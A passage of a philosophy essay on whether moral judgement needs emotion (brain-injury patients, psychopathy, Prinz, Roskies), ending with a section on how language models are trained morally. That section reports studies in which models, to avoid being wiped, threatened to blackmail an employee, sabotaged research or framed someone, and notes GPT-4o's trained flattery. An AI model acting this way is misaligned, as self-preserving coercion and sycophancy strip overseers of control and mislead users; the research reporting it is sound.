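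This result suggests another way to read the brain-injury studies, because Koenigs and Taber-Thomas both asked people what they would do. If lack of emotion affects choices more than judgements, the patients' moral judgements may have been closer to normal than their answers suggest. But the experiment on failed attempts asked about permissibility, and VMPFC patients still gave abnormal answers, so the difference between asking what people would do and asking what is permissible can't explain all the abnormal answers.

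Age may also matter. SPSP's *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?* describes a broader range of abnormalities in moral reasoning among young offenders than among adults with psychopathic traits. It suggests that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may get better at making a good impression. If moral reasoning matures while guilt and empathy remain weak, people can learn moral rules late and with little help from those emotions. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same people from adolescence into adulthood.

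### How far each group supports each kind of dependence

Adults with VMPFC damage feel much less guilt and empathy, but they still know moral rules and reject plainly selfish harm. These findings count against the strongest form of present dependence. Studies of these adults also support a weaker form, since feeling appears to help people resolve conflicts between rules and condemn harmful intentions. The early-injury cases support developmental dependence, but only for people who learn morality in the usual way, and the evidence concerns unselfish choices more than knowledge of rules.

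Psychopathy, by contrast, suggests that children may not need normal guilt and empathy to learn the content of moral rules. Most people with the disorder lacked these emotions as children, yet they can apparently state and classify moral rules. They did not grow up without any emotion, however. They can get angry and want rewards, and fear of punishment or a wish to please may have been enough for them to learn the rules. Guilt and empathy may still be needed for giving other people's interests their usual weight.

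| Group | Stating rules | Judging new cases | Separating moral from conventional rules | Acting | Dependence supported | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMPFC damage in adulthood | Largely intact | Normal in easy cases; unusual in hard personal dilemmas and failed attempts | Evidence missing | Poor decisions, usually without theft or violence | Present dependence for some judgements, not for knowing rules | Surviving emotion; poor imagination or valuation |
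| Early frontotemporal dementia | Largely intact | Normal in an impersonal dilemma; unusual in a personal one | Evidence missing | Often inappropriate | Present dependence for some judgements | Spreading damage to knowledge and self-control |
| VMPFC damage in childhood | Evidence missing; immature reasons in two patients | More selfish choices; normal when lying protects others | Evidence missing | Theft, lying and aggression in two patients | Developmental dependence | Poor learning from punishment; wider brain damage; less practice |
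| Psychopathy | Largely intact | Small average differences | Poor in Blair's study; no link with total score for Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl | More crime and harm to others | Little developmental dependence for knowing rules; perhaps some for caring about them | Surviving emotion; wish to look good; differences within the disorder |

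## Whether a principle held without feeling is still a moral judgement

Adults with VMPFC damage feel little guilt or empathy, but they still say that stealing is wrong. This seems to show that people can judge morally without feeling anything at the time. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some of these patients affirm moral principles.
2. They lack the feelings that normally go with those principles.
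3. Their affirmations are moral judgements.
4. So moral judgement does not require present emotion.

Nobody disputes that the patients state moral principles. In *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*, Fileva and Tresan quote an interview in which Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio questioned E.V.R., the former accountant with frontal-lobe damage. Asked about a man who stole food because he couldn't support his three starving children, E.V.R. said that the theft was wrong as "a matter of principle" and that the man should have begged instead. They also described a psychiatrist who refused to treat the nightmares of a castaway who had killed his companion for food. E.V.R. said the refusal was wrong because the psychiatrist's duty was to treat patients, not to judge them.

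The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to show that the patients still have the feelings or that they aren't making moral judgements.

### Feelings that may have survived

A defender of Prinz can say that the patients haven't lost enough emotion to count against his theory. On that theory, a believer needs only a disposition to feel, and VMPFC damage leaves some emotion intact, especially anger. None of the experiments checked whether a patient who condemned a particular act would feel anything on seeing someone do it.

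This reply makes it hard to explain why a patient would hold a moral belief firmly. The patients' guilt and empathy are much weaker than normal, so if moral beliefs consisted of dispositions to feel, we might expect their beliefs to be weak too. But E.V.R. answered without hesitation and appealed to principle. If a faint disposition to feel is enough for such a firm belief, something other than feeling must make it firm.

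The patients therefore support only the limited conclusion that people can judge without normal emotion. The stronger conclusion would require someone with no disposition to feel anything about the act. We can imagine that the man at lunch is such a person, who says hitting is wrong but would feel nothing if he saw a stranger slap a child. Whether he is making a moral judgement doesn't depend on what any patient feels.

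### Whether the patients believe what they say

In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that patients with VMPFC damage are counterexamples to motivational internalism, because they make moral judgements that don't motivate them. Michael Cholbi replied that the patients may have no moral beliefs to motivate them. Roskies answered him in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006). The two agree that the patients understand moral words, reason normally about moral problems and aren't trying to deceive anyone, but disagree about whether this is enough for them to have moral beliefs.

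Cholbi points out that people can reason well from claims they don't believe. An atheist, for example, can work out what a Catholic should think about contraception. Roskies answers that this kind of reasoning yields only conditional conclusions, such as "If it is wrong to enslave people, it is also wrong to sell them." If someone simply asks whether it is wrong to sell people, a patient who says yes must be relying on the claim that slavery is wrong.

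Cholbi suggests that the patients merely suppose moral claims rather than believe them. But these suppositions would have the same content as the beliefs the patients held before their injuries, and the patients would use them to answer the same questions. Roskies thinks Cholbi needs to explain how brain damage could turn a belief into a supposition while leaving the patient's understanding intact. Cholbi also suspects that people in experiments say what they think is expected. Roskies replies that healthy participants may do the same, and that patients who behave inappropriately during experiments don't seem especially keen to conform.

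Cholbi has a better argument, based on behaviour. If a woman says that the ice is too thin to bear her weight and then strolls across it, we doubt that she believes what she said. We might have the same doubt about a patient who says that breaking promises is wrong and then breaks them without discomfort. Roskies replies that the argument depends on how closely belief and behaviour have to match. If believing that promise-breaking is wrong requires some motivation to avoid it, then Cholbi has assumed internalism, the claim in dispute. If people with that belief merely tend to have the motivation, the patients may be exceptions.

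Cholbi's most unusual argument is that VMPFC patients can't be trusted to report their own moral beliefs because they are bad at telling what others believe. Roskies objects that people often know their own beliefs without being able to attribute them to anyone else. Fermat, for instance, could know that he believed his famous theorem without having grounds to think anyone else did. The evidence also concerns a different ability. The patients do badly on tests that ask them to spot a tactless remark, which requires some sense of how the listener will feel, but they do normally on the standard test of whether someone understands that other people can have false beliefs.

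Roskies proposes that people need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (VMPFC) to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them, and she compares it to the hippocampus. A man with hippocampal damage can't form new memories of facts and events, but nobody doubts that he believes the old ones he recounts. On her account, VMPFC damage cuts the route by which moral thoughts normally set off emotion and motivation. That route depends on how human brains happen to be wired, so a moral belief can exist without producing either.

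The comparison with amnesia shows that people can keep an ability after losing the brain region they needed to acquire it, but not that this has happened with moral belief. Roskies's evidence for that is the patients' answers, which she describes as the same as other people's. Later experiments found that such patients answer differently from other people about hard dilemmas and failed attempts to harm. But a patient who gives an unusual answer to a direct moral question has still answered it, so these findings don't refute her point about slavery.

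Kennett and Fine, in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*, also discuss whether such patients are counterexamples to internalism. Roskies cites them for several defences of internalism. One is that the patients do have some moral motivation. That would help internalists, but it would be no objection to the argument from the patients, because someone might be motivated without feeling an emotion. Another is that the patients use moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense, so that "stealing is wrong" means roughly that stealing is what people call "wrong". Cholbi explicitly declines to say this about VMPFC patients.

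Eggers argues that a similar interpretation of psychopathy is circular. Some philosophers hold that people with psychopathy make no genuine moral judgements because they fail to separate moral rules from conventions. But researchers detect this failure by asking questions such as whether hitting would be wrong if a teacher allowed it, and the answer is itself a moral judgement. It would be odd to use people's moral judgements as evidence that they make none. We could avoid this by treating their answers as non-moral, but only if we had already decided that they can't make moral judgements.

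### The anthropologist

Prinz has a more developed account of moral talk without feeling. In *The emotional basis of moral judgments* (2006), he argues that ordinary moral judgements motivate in themselves, and that those that don't are parasitic on those that do. A person who calmly says that an act is wrong may be expressing a sentiment that isn't producing any emotion at the time, like Ruth in her lecture. Otherwise, he is reporting other people's values, as an anthropologist might.

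Suppose an anthropologist lives in a village where people think it wrong to whistle after dark. She tells a visitor, "It's wrong to whistle after dark here," although she herself has nothing against it. Her remark makes sense only because the villagers disapprove of the whistling. If nobody had ever disapproved of anything, she would have no values to report.

We can test whether the man at lunch is like the anthropologist, who would stop saying that whistling was wrong if the villagers dropped their rule. Suppose he learned that everyone in his country had come to approve of hitting. If he said that hitting was now all right, we could conclude that he had been reporting their values. But if he said that they had all made a terrible mistake, he would be disagreeing with the people whose values he was supposedly reporting.

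Prinz's two explanations also leave out the man's own past. He learned that hitting is wrong when he still had feelings about it, so he didn't have to borrow the idea from others. Similarly, a woman who loses her sight at forty still believes that bananas are yellow, and unlike someone blind from birth, she learned it by seeing them. Her belief depends on that earlier experience, but she can still hold it without being able to see.

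Prinz could instead compare a moral principle to love. A man who has got over a divorce can remember that he loved his wife without still loving her. If a moral principle is an attitude, like love, it ends when the feelings do. If it is a belief about certain acts, it can outlast them, as the blind woman's belief about bananas outlasts her sight. Each comparison assumes one side's view of what a moral principle is.

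The man at lunch differs from a former husband in one respect. A former husband has usually stopped doing what a husband does, such as choosing his wife's birthday presents. The man still applies his principle to new cases, argues with people who reject it and would reconsider it if they gave him good reasons, as we expect of someone who holds a principle rather than someone who merely remembers having held it.

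### Prinz's Vulcans

In *Star Trek*, the Vulcans are a logical people who keep their emotions under strict control. Prinz considers a Vulcan species with no emotions at all, and asks whether they could have moral concepts. His argument against this can be set out in four steps:

1. Vulcans have only concepts that a creature can have without emotions.
2. No emotion-free concept picks out what "wrong" refers to.
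3. So no Vulcan concept picks out what "wrong" refers to.
4. So Vulcans cannot judge that an act is wrong, except by borrowing the idea from creatures with emotions.

The argument depends on the claim about emotion-free concepts. Prinz accepts this claim because he thinks every attempt to define "wrong" without mentioning emotion will fail, since the acts people condemn have nothing in common except that people disapprove of them. Suppose a Vulcan decides that "wrong" must mean "reduces the total amount of happiness". He will meet people who condemn a man for breaking a promise to his dying mother, though she never found out and nobody was any less happy. If he switches to "breaks a promise", he cannot explain why they condemn cruelty to animals.

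However, this suggests that the Vulcan could define "wrong" as "whatever makes humans disposed to feel anger, disgust, guilt or shame in the relevant way". If Prinz is right about wrongness, this definition picks out exactly the right acts. It mentions emotions, but the Vulcan could understand it without having any, just as a deaf scientist can understand a good deal about sound. The premise is therefore false unless "emotion-free" also rules out concepts that are *about* emotions. If it does, we can no longer assume that Vulcans have only emotion-free concepts.

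Prinz can reply that this Vulcan would be another anthropologist, able to tell which acts were wrong without disapproving of them himself. That may be so, but it is a claim about what it takes to make a moral judgement. The argument was meant to establish that claim from what the word "wrong" refers to, and it fails to do so.

Cornell realists would reject the premise for a different reason. As Fileva and Tresan describe them, these philosophers identify moral properties with natural properties related to welfare. If they are right, a Vulcan could find out which acts are wrong by studying how those acts affect people's lives, and the people who condemned the man for breaking his promise might be mistaken. Prinz has arguments against this view, but he can't add the Vulcans to them, because the premise about concepts already assumes that the view is false.

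Richard Boyd, one of the Cornell realists, still gives emotion an important practical role. On his account, people mostly learn how others are doing by imagining being in their place, and this makes them sympathise. A person without sympathy would therefore probably be poor at recognising moral facts as well as indifferent to them. A being with a different psychology, such as a Vulcan, might have another way of learning that someone is suffering.

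In *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, May imagines a similar alien species and holds that, with unlimited time and resources, such creatures could make distinctively moral judgements without emotions. But he thinks a creature that could reason but had no goals or desires would probably be unable to make full moral judgements. This requirement is weaker than Prinz's, since someone can want people to be safe without being disposed to feel guilt or anger.

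### Needing emotion to learn but not to judge

Rationalists can accept the argument from the patients and still explain why people who lack normal emotion from early childhood often have moral problems. May suggests that emotions might be necessary for normal moral development and for motivation, but not for mature moral judgement. Small children must start learning about other people before they can speak well or follow a complicated argument. Far more goes on around them than they can attend to, and emotions quickly draw their attention to what matters. A boy upset by his sister's crying looks at her instead of the cat. Once he has the concept of harming someone, he can recognise harm without being upset.

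May also thinks that brain research has blurred the line between reasoning and feeling. People with Capgras syndrome, for example, recognise a relative's face but lack the usual feeling of familiarity, and may conclude that the relative is an impostor. Recognising a relative therefore seems to involve slight affect, even though it isn't a moral or emotional judgement. If all thinking involves such affect, its presence in moral judgement doesn't distinguish moral judgement from other kinds. May adds that full emotions often come after the moral judgement. He cites experiments in which brain-wave recordings suggested that people judged an act immoral some milliseconds before they judged it disgusting. Prinz could reply that disgust is only one moral emotion and that the participants may already have been angry.

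This matters for the man at lunch because we have supposed only that he has lost any disposition to feel emotions about hitting, and he may still have some slight negative affect when he thinks about it. Haidt could then count the man's answer as an intuition, and May could count it as an inference. Only a theory that requires full emotions, or dispositions to have them, would have to treat it as less than an ordinary moral belief.

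Eggers goes further than May and denies that the evidence shows emotion is needed even for learning morality. The two adults injured in infancy also had cognitive problems, so one could just as well conclude that people need certain cognitive abilities to learn morality. He also thinks a rationalist should expect emotion to be useful, because applying a rule against harming others requires knowing what hurts them, and a person who has felt little may get this wrong.

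Eggers finds Prinz's claim that emotions are sufficient for moral judgement ambiguous. It could mean that a person can't have certain emotions without making a moral judgement, or only that emotions can alter moral judgements in combination with other causes. Prinz's experiments with bitter drinks and irritating noise could at most support the weaker claim. Eggers also argues that if disgust causes someone's judgement, the judgement can't be the disgust, because nothing causes itself. The judgement might be a further emotion, but it might also be a belief, just as fear of flying can make people believe a crash is more likely than it is.

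### Reliving the past and imagining the future

Some rationalists object to the argument from the patients because they think a moral judge needs more than the argument requires. Gerrans and Kennett (2010), in *Neurosentimentalism and moral agency*, complain that both sides focus on the mind at the moment of judgement. It takes an agent to make decisions, and they argue that an agent must be able to relive her past and imagine herself in her future. Psychologists call this *mental time travel*. A woman uses it when she recalls how ill she felt after last year's office party and pictures herself at this year's.

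As Fileva and Tresan define it, mental time travel is something one does actively, it involves experience and not just knowledge, and the experience includes oneself. A man who merely knows that he once let down a friend isn't travelling in time. He has to relive doing it. They reconstruct Gerrans and Kennett's main argument like this:

1. Moral judgements are essentially normative, which means roughly that they bear on what someone ought to do.
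2. They can be normative only for moral agents.
3. So only moral agents can make moral judgements.
4. Moral agency requires mental time travel.
5. So moral judgement requires mental time travel.

If the argument works, it is a problem for Prinz as well as Roskies. A person could have a sentiment, or a belief that cannot motivate, without being able to relive anything.

Gerrans and Kennett also use patient cases to argue that people without normal mental time travel can judge what others should do but have difficulty applying such judgements to themselves. E.V.R. could take hours to choose a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each place to see how busy it was. Another patient, who had amnesia, was no longer fit to work full time. The psychologist Donald Stuss asked her to sit in her supervisor's chair and advise an employee with her problems, and she sensibly recommended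 a disability pension. Back in her own chair, she insisted that she would return to work and be back to normal within a year or two.

Fileva and Tresan are not persuaded. Choosing a restaurant isn't usually a moral matter, and nobody reports that E.V.R. found it easier to choose restaurants for other people. The woman may have been thinking wishfully about her own prospects, as many healthy people do. Fileva and Tresan also describe a better test case, H.M., who could form no new memories of events. He said he couldn't have become a brain surgeon because blood might spurt onto his glasses and cause him to injure a patient. This looks like a moral judgement about what he should do. He may have first had this thought before his operation, but if so, he kept the judgement after losing much of his ability to relive the past. Studies that directly tested people with amnesia also found that they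 could still make moral judgements.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't prove that moral judgement requires mental time travel. It might only show that humans find it hard to judge without it. Fileva and Tresan therefore concentrate on the claim that only agents can judge. They think it more plausible that moral agency depends on moral judgement. A moral agent is someone who can guide her behaviour by her moral judgements, so she needs both the judgements and some control over what she does. A child might know that it is wrong to bite his brother before he can stop himself. Gerrans and Kennett would answer that a judgement isn't truly normative for someone who can't be guided by it, but this relies on a rationalist view of normativity that neither Prinz nor Roskies shares.

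Zarpentine (2016), in *Moral Judgement, Agency and Affect*, defends sentimentalism more directly. He argues that Gerrans and Kennett misread the research on the VMPFC and overlook how affective mechanisms work over time. Cached values, for example, connect a person's past experience to later decisions even if the person never relives any episode.

The man at lunch would pass Gerrans and Kennett's test, which requires him to be able to recall his past and imagine his future, even if he isn't doing so when he judges. He doesn't think about his sister's crying when he answers his colleague, but he could probably recall it if he tried, and he can imagine hitting someone and being sorry afterwards. Their argument therefore gives no reason to deny that he makes a moral judgement, though it might count against someone with profound amnesia.

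### What a principle is for

People use a moral principle in at least three ways. They state it, they extend or revise it for new cases, and it may motivate them to act. Some of the disagreement above arises because the arguments concern different uses.

Roskies and Cholbi mainly dispute whether the patients mean the principles they state. They agree that these principles fail to motivate the patients, but disagree about whether this is a reason to doubt that the patients believe them. Prinz's remarks about the anthropologist and the Vulcans also concern what someone means when he states a principle. Internalism, by contrast, connects stating a principle with acting on it, as do Gerrans and Kennett, who think an adequate account of moral judgement has to explain how it guides an agent.

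VMPFC damage can separate these uses. May says patients generally know how one ought to choose but have trouble deciding what to do themselves. A patient might know that organic apples are healthier and still be unable to decide between them and a tastier variety in front of her. One woman with this damage often spends all day on the sofa because she finds it agonising to decide what to do next. It would be strange to infer that she has no beliefs about what is worth doing.

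To extend a principle to a new case, a person has to remember the reason for it as well as the words. Suppose a man's colleague starts choking at lunch, and he has to decide whether his rule against hitting forbids a hard blow on the back. He can't tell from the sentence "hitting is wrong" alone, but if he also remembers that hitting is wrong *because it hurts people*, he can see that the rule doesn't forbid a blow meant to help. He doesn't need to feel anything to work this out, so a principle remembered as a fact, without the feeling, can still be extended.

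The question is harder when principles conflict. In 2002 a German police chief had to decide whether to threaten a kidnapper with torture in the hope of finding an eleven-year-old boy alive. He ordered the threat, but the boy was already dead, and a court later convicted the officers of assault. *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (Christensen and Gomila, 2026) uses this case to argue that conflict sets off moral reasoning. In the paper's experiments, people rated from 1 to 7 how inclined they would be to cause harm in various dilemmas. They gave ratings at either extreme faster than ratings near the middle. They also tended to refuse to cause harm more often in dilemmas that other people had found more emotionally arousing.

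These findings fit Koenigs and colleagues' explanation for their patients' answers, which is that feeling helps people settle conflicts between rules. However, Christensen and Gomila's participants said what they would do, not what was right, so their answers may reflect choices about action as much as moral judgements.

Revision matters most to Jones, who thinks a genuine moral judgement must respond to reasons. Her requirement favours neither judgements made with feeling nor those made without it. A man who feels strong revulsion may be unable to give up a condemnation he knows is unfounded, but someone who has memorised a rule without learning its purpose can be just as stubborn.

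The argument from the patients is therefore most convincing about stating principles and applying them in straightforward cases. It is weaker when principles conflict, and it gives no reason to think that a principle held without feeling will move people to act as reliably as one they care about.

### Whether an emotional origin weakens a principle

Suppose the man tells his colleague how he learned not to hit, and she says, "So you only believe it because your father shouted at you." She may be right about the cause, but it doesn't follow that he is wrong about hitting. Rejecting a belief merely because of how someone came to hold it is the *genetic fallacy*. A girl may first believe that smoking causes cancer because a frightening aunt told her so, but that doesn't weaken the evidence about smoking.

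Still, the origin of a belief can matter. If I learn that the clock I read the time from had stopped, I lose my reason for believing the time it showed, even though that time may be right. Similarly, the colleague has raised a fair question about whether the man has any reason for his belief apart from the shouting, but she hasn't shown that hitting is acceptable.

Suppose a man learned as a boy not to hit because his father shouted at him and his sister cried when he hurt her. The shouting was a poor source of moral knowledge, since it could have taught him just as effectively not to whistle at the table. But his distress at his sister's crying was a response to her pain, which is a reason against hitting on almost any moral theory. So a principle that began in emotion needn't be right only by luck. An emotion can be how someone first notices a fact that justifies the principle, and he can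 still know that fact after the emotion has gone.

A sceptic could object that this only moves the problem. Perhaps evolution made people care about one another's pain because this helped our ancestors survive, and would have done so whether or not causing pain was really wrong. Cullity (2006), in *As You Were*, thinks that some writers have drawn overly radical conclusions from research on emotion and the evolutionary origins of morality. But he thinks the most important question this research raises is how far we can trust our moral experience, given what explains it. The objection doesn't especially threaten principles that began in emotion, because a philosopher who calmly reasons from the premise that pain is bad relies on the same evolved concern.

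Prinz is committed to a different answer. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Emotional Construction of Morals*, he takes from Nietzsche a genealogical approach, which examines where moral values came from, but he also holds that an act is bad because it causes disapproval in a community of moralisers. If so, there is no further fact about wrongness for emotions to fail to detect. Oddly, when the man who has lost all feeling about hitting says that it is wrong, his claim may still be true because other people disapprove of hitting, but his own sentiments no longer help make it true.

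Rationalists care most about whether the man would change his mind for good reasons. In *Is cognitive penetrability the mark of the moral* (2006), Gerrans and Kennett borrow a distinction from the study of perception. A visual illusion persists even when we know it is an illusion, whereas we can revise an ordinary belief when we learn more. They argue that if someone keeps making a judgement automatically while evidence and arguments against it accumulate, it was never justified.

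Suppose the man has always made an exception for smacking naughty children, and then reads good evidence that smacking harms them. If he gives up the exception, he is treating harm as the reason hitting is wrong, and the justification for his principle no longer depends on his father's shouting. If no evidence could change his mind, he would be unjustified even if he were calm.

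## How language models are trained to behave morally

The man at lunch felt something about hitting as a child, whatever he feels now. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, had no childhood in which to form such feelings. It can still produce the sentence "hitting people is wrong", give a reason and apply the principle to a new case.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, "My four-year-old keeps hitting his sister. Should I smack him?" The chatbot advises against it and suggests showing the boy how upset his sister is. Developers get answers like this by training the model in several stages, and human emotion enters the training in a different way at each stage.

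### Predicting what people wrote

Training begins with a large collection of text, most of it written by people. The model processes a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, every *token*, which may be only part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that came next in the text more probable. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. If the text reads "hitting people is wrong" and the model gave "wrong" a probability of 0.2 after the first three words, the penalty is about 1.6. At 0.5, it is about 0.7. Developers repeat this process over trillions of tokens and call it *pretraining*.

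People wrote much of that text while angry, ashamed or in love, or about others who were. A model can better predict the next line of a novel in which a father has just slapped his daughter if it has learned that such fathers often apologise or make excuses. The model therefore learns which acts people condemn, how harshly, and which excuses they accept. A writer's anger affects the model only through its effect on the text.

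The text also contains people who recommend smacking and villains who enjoy it. After pretraining alone, the model might continue the parent's question with good advice, bad advice or another question from the same forum. Some of these tendencies seem to survive later training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested the company's model Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on patterns of AI behaviour it learned in pretraining, many of which come from science fiction.

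### What a rating leaves out

Developers next train the model on sample conversations, so that it answers questions instead of producing more questions. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers. A rater might see one answer that recommends smacking children and one that advises against it, and choose the second.

A separate program, the *preference model*, learns to predict these choices. It typically gives each answer a score, r, and calculates the probability that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is 73 per cent. The language model then writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well. This process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

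One rater may have rejected the smacking advice because it upset her, and another because it was badly written. Their choices look identical in the data. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a preference record consists only of a prompt, two responses and a selection, so it may rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. The model is therefore trained on the first rater's choice without any record that she was distressed.

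Raters' likes and dislikes can nevertheless shape a model in ways nobody would defend. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry opinion piece on an internet forum, traces the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o model to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made the flattery much worse. Presumably many users pressed thumbs-up because they enjoyed the praise, without judging that a chatbot ought to flatter people.

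The result of this stage is most like a cached value, one of the three things that learning may leave behind in a person. But the boy's cached value came from his sister's tears and his father's shouting, while the model's tendencies come from scores that represent someone else's approval.

### Written principles and the reasons for them

A developer can also write down the principles it wants a model to follow, as Anthropic did in a list it called a constitution. A model then does some of the human raters' work by comparing two answers against the principles. Nolan (2026), writing in *Fortune*, gives the example of choosing the response that is least racist or sexist. The model in training still receives a score, but the score is now based on written principles. Feelings enter this process through the people who wrote the principles, who had presumably been angered by racism at some time,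 and through the judging model's earlier training on human text.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains its reasons. Anthropic argued that models need to understand why their developers want certain behaviour to apply broad principles in new situations rather than follow specific rules mechanically. It granted that specific rules can make a model more predictable. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the document keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, and that Anthropic uses the document in training to generate artificial examples and rank responses. Anthropic writes in the constitution that it hopes Claude will understand the reasoning behind even these prohibitions and "ideally agree" with it.

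OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it describes as a target to train towards and test against. It does not claim that its models already meet this target. The same caution applies to Anthropic's constitution, because a document about how a model should behave is poor evidence of how the model actually behaves.

The argument for explaining rules to a model resembles Martin Hoffman's argument for explaining them to children. But Hoffman thought explanations worked through the child's empathy and guilt, so if they also work for models, it may be for some other reason.

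### Whether reasons teach better than examples

Kutasov and colleagues compared the two directly. Earlier research had found that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, on average, across three such dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

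They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar trap and avoided it. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new examples in which the AI again did the right thing but spent more of its answer discussing its ethical obligations. Training on the best set of these brought the rate down to about 3 per cent.

In another set of examples, a user asked for advice about a dilemma and the AI, which faced no trap itself, gave a careful answer in line with the constitution. This set was about a twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of traps and worked about as well. The quality of the answers mattered. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

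This is good evidence that examples of correct actions are not enough, because every example in the first two sets showed one. It is weaker evidence that the reasons made the difference, because the researchers got the more thoughtful answers by telling the model that wrote them to be deeply opposed to deception and to leave final decisions to humans. Those answers may therefore have conveyed a firmer commitment as well as better arguments. By "reasoning", the researchers mean the explanation that a user can read, since they had switched off the model's private working. They say they don't fully understand why their methods succeed.

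Narrow training generalised poorly, as one would expect of a memorised rule. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on artificial traps, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations unlike the traps, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with fictional stories about admirable AIs. In one such experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Some of the stories described a character's inner monologue or how it dealt with its emotions, for example by staying calm in a difficult conversation. Human feeling influences this training only indirectly, because a language model wrote the stories, drawing on what it had learned from human writers. The researchers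 don't know whether the emotional passages helped or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

OpenAI had less success with fiction. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes training one copy of a small model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. The documents also explained why each AI had rejected the alternative. OpenAI then trained both copies, and a third that had seen neither set, in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy with the good examples chose well most often. In realistic conversations, the two copies trained on the documents scored about the same, and when they worked as agents, neither differed from the third. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples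 did better than the copy trained on good ones.

This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the documents were not about a constitution and OpenAI deliberately left out the safety training that normally follows. But it does show that a model can be trained on many explained examples of good conduct without behaving any better.

OpenAI later got broad improvements without using preparatory documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in realistic conversations. The model did better than an equally trained comparison model on 44 of 53 evaluations, and training on health conversations alone reduced deception and other misbehaviour elsewhere. Practice with rewards can therefore generalise widely even if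 the model isn't first taught a set of principles. However, one of the rewarded traits was the ability to explain one's own thinking, so the training involved more than bare examples.

### A principle with no childhood behind it

The trained model's statement that hitting is wrong resembles a semanticised principle in some respects. The model can make it without retrieving any particular document, just as the man can say so without thinking of his sister. Pretraining also tends to keep what many passages share, as the cortex does with repeated events.

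But semanticisation happens to a person's own memories. The model never had distress about hitting that later faded. It started with other people's sentences, many of which were already general, so its answers can't show whether a principle survives the loss of the feelings that produced it. Adina Roskies's comparison with amnesia doesn't apply to the model either, because it concerns people whose VMPFC worked when they acquired their moral concepts.

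Haidt's American visitor to Orissa, who has read about the rules for shoes and temples but never felt that breaking them was wrong, is a closer match, as is the anthropologist who reports that whistling after dark is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in models trained on the constitution, which gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and "what do you think". The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, and they take it to mean that the model had not fully taken on Claude's character. Like the anthropologist, such a model may partly be describing someone else's values. But small changes in wording alter many of these models' answers, so the difference may mean less than they suggest.

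Even the anthropologist has moral feelings about other matters. If the model has none about anything, its case is more extreme than hers, and developmental dependence has to be divided into dependence on the learner's own emotions and dependence on the emotions of the people it learns from. The model did not need to feel distress to learn what people say about hitting. But the text it learned from depended on human distress, in the way that disgust helped some rules of etiquette survive for centuries. If cruelty had never upset anyone, people would have written far less against it. Prinz could say that the model got its moral concepts from creatures with emotions, as his Vulcans would have to. A rationalist could answer that the text also contains arguments, and plain descriptions of what injuries do to people, from which a model might learn why hitting is wrong. Settling this would require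 training a model on the writings of people without emotions, and no such writings exist.

### Neither of Haidt's columns

In a table in his 2001 article, Haidt writes that reasoning can run on a machine, whereas intuition depends on a particular brain and body. He describes intuition as context-dependent pattern matching that works by parallel distributed processing, in which many simple units operate at once. He describes reasoning as manipulating symbols one step at a time, in the same way whatever the context.

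Some older programs for moral decisions fit the reasoning column well. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, describes one called MedEthEx, which applied four principles of medical ethics to a patient's case. Users could trace the logical steps behind each recommendation.

A language model has most of the features in the intuition column. It learns patterns from examples, its units work in parallel, and its answers vary with context. Brophy argues that such systems approximate patterns of behaviour in their data rather than follow rules in any robust sense. He adds that their explanations often come after the decision and may not reflect the process that produced it, which is roughly what Haidt says about people. Yet a language model doesn't depend on one particular body, since a company can copy its parameters to thousands of computers and get much the same behaviour. The model also produces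 its text one token at a time, and many recent models write out a long series of steps before answering, which looks more like the reasoning column.

So this kind of pattern-matching can occur without a body, even though Haidt listed it alongside dependence on one. This doesn't refute his theory of human judgement, since his table lists general features of two human systems and doesn't claim that those features must always occur together. His definition of a moral intuition also requires an affective valence. A model that quickly matches patterns meets part of that definition, but it may lack the affective valence, which matters most to sentimentalists.

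### Tests that look beyond the verdict

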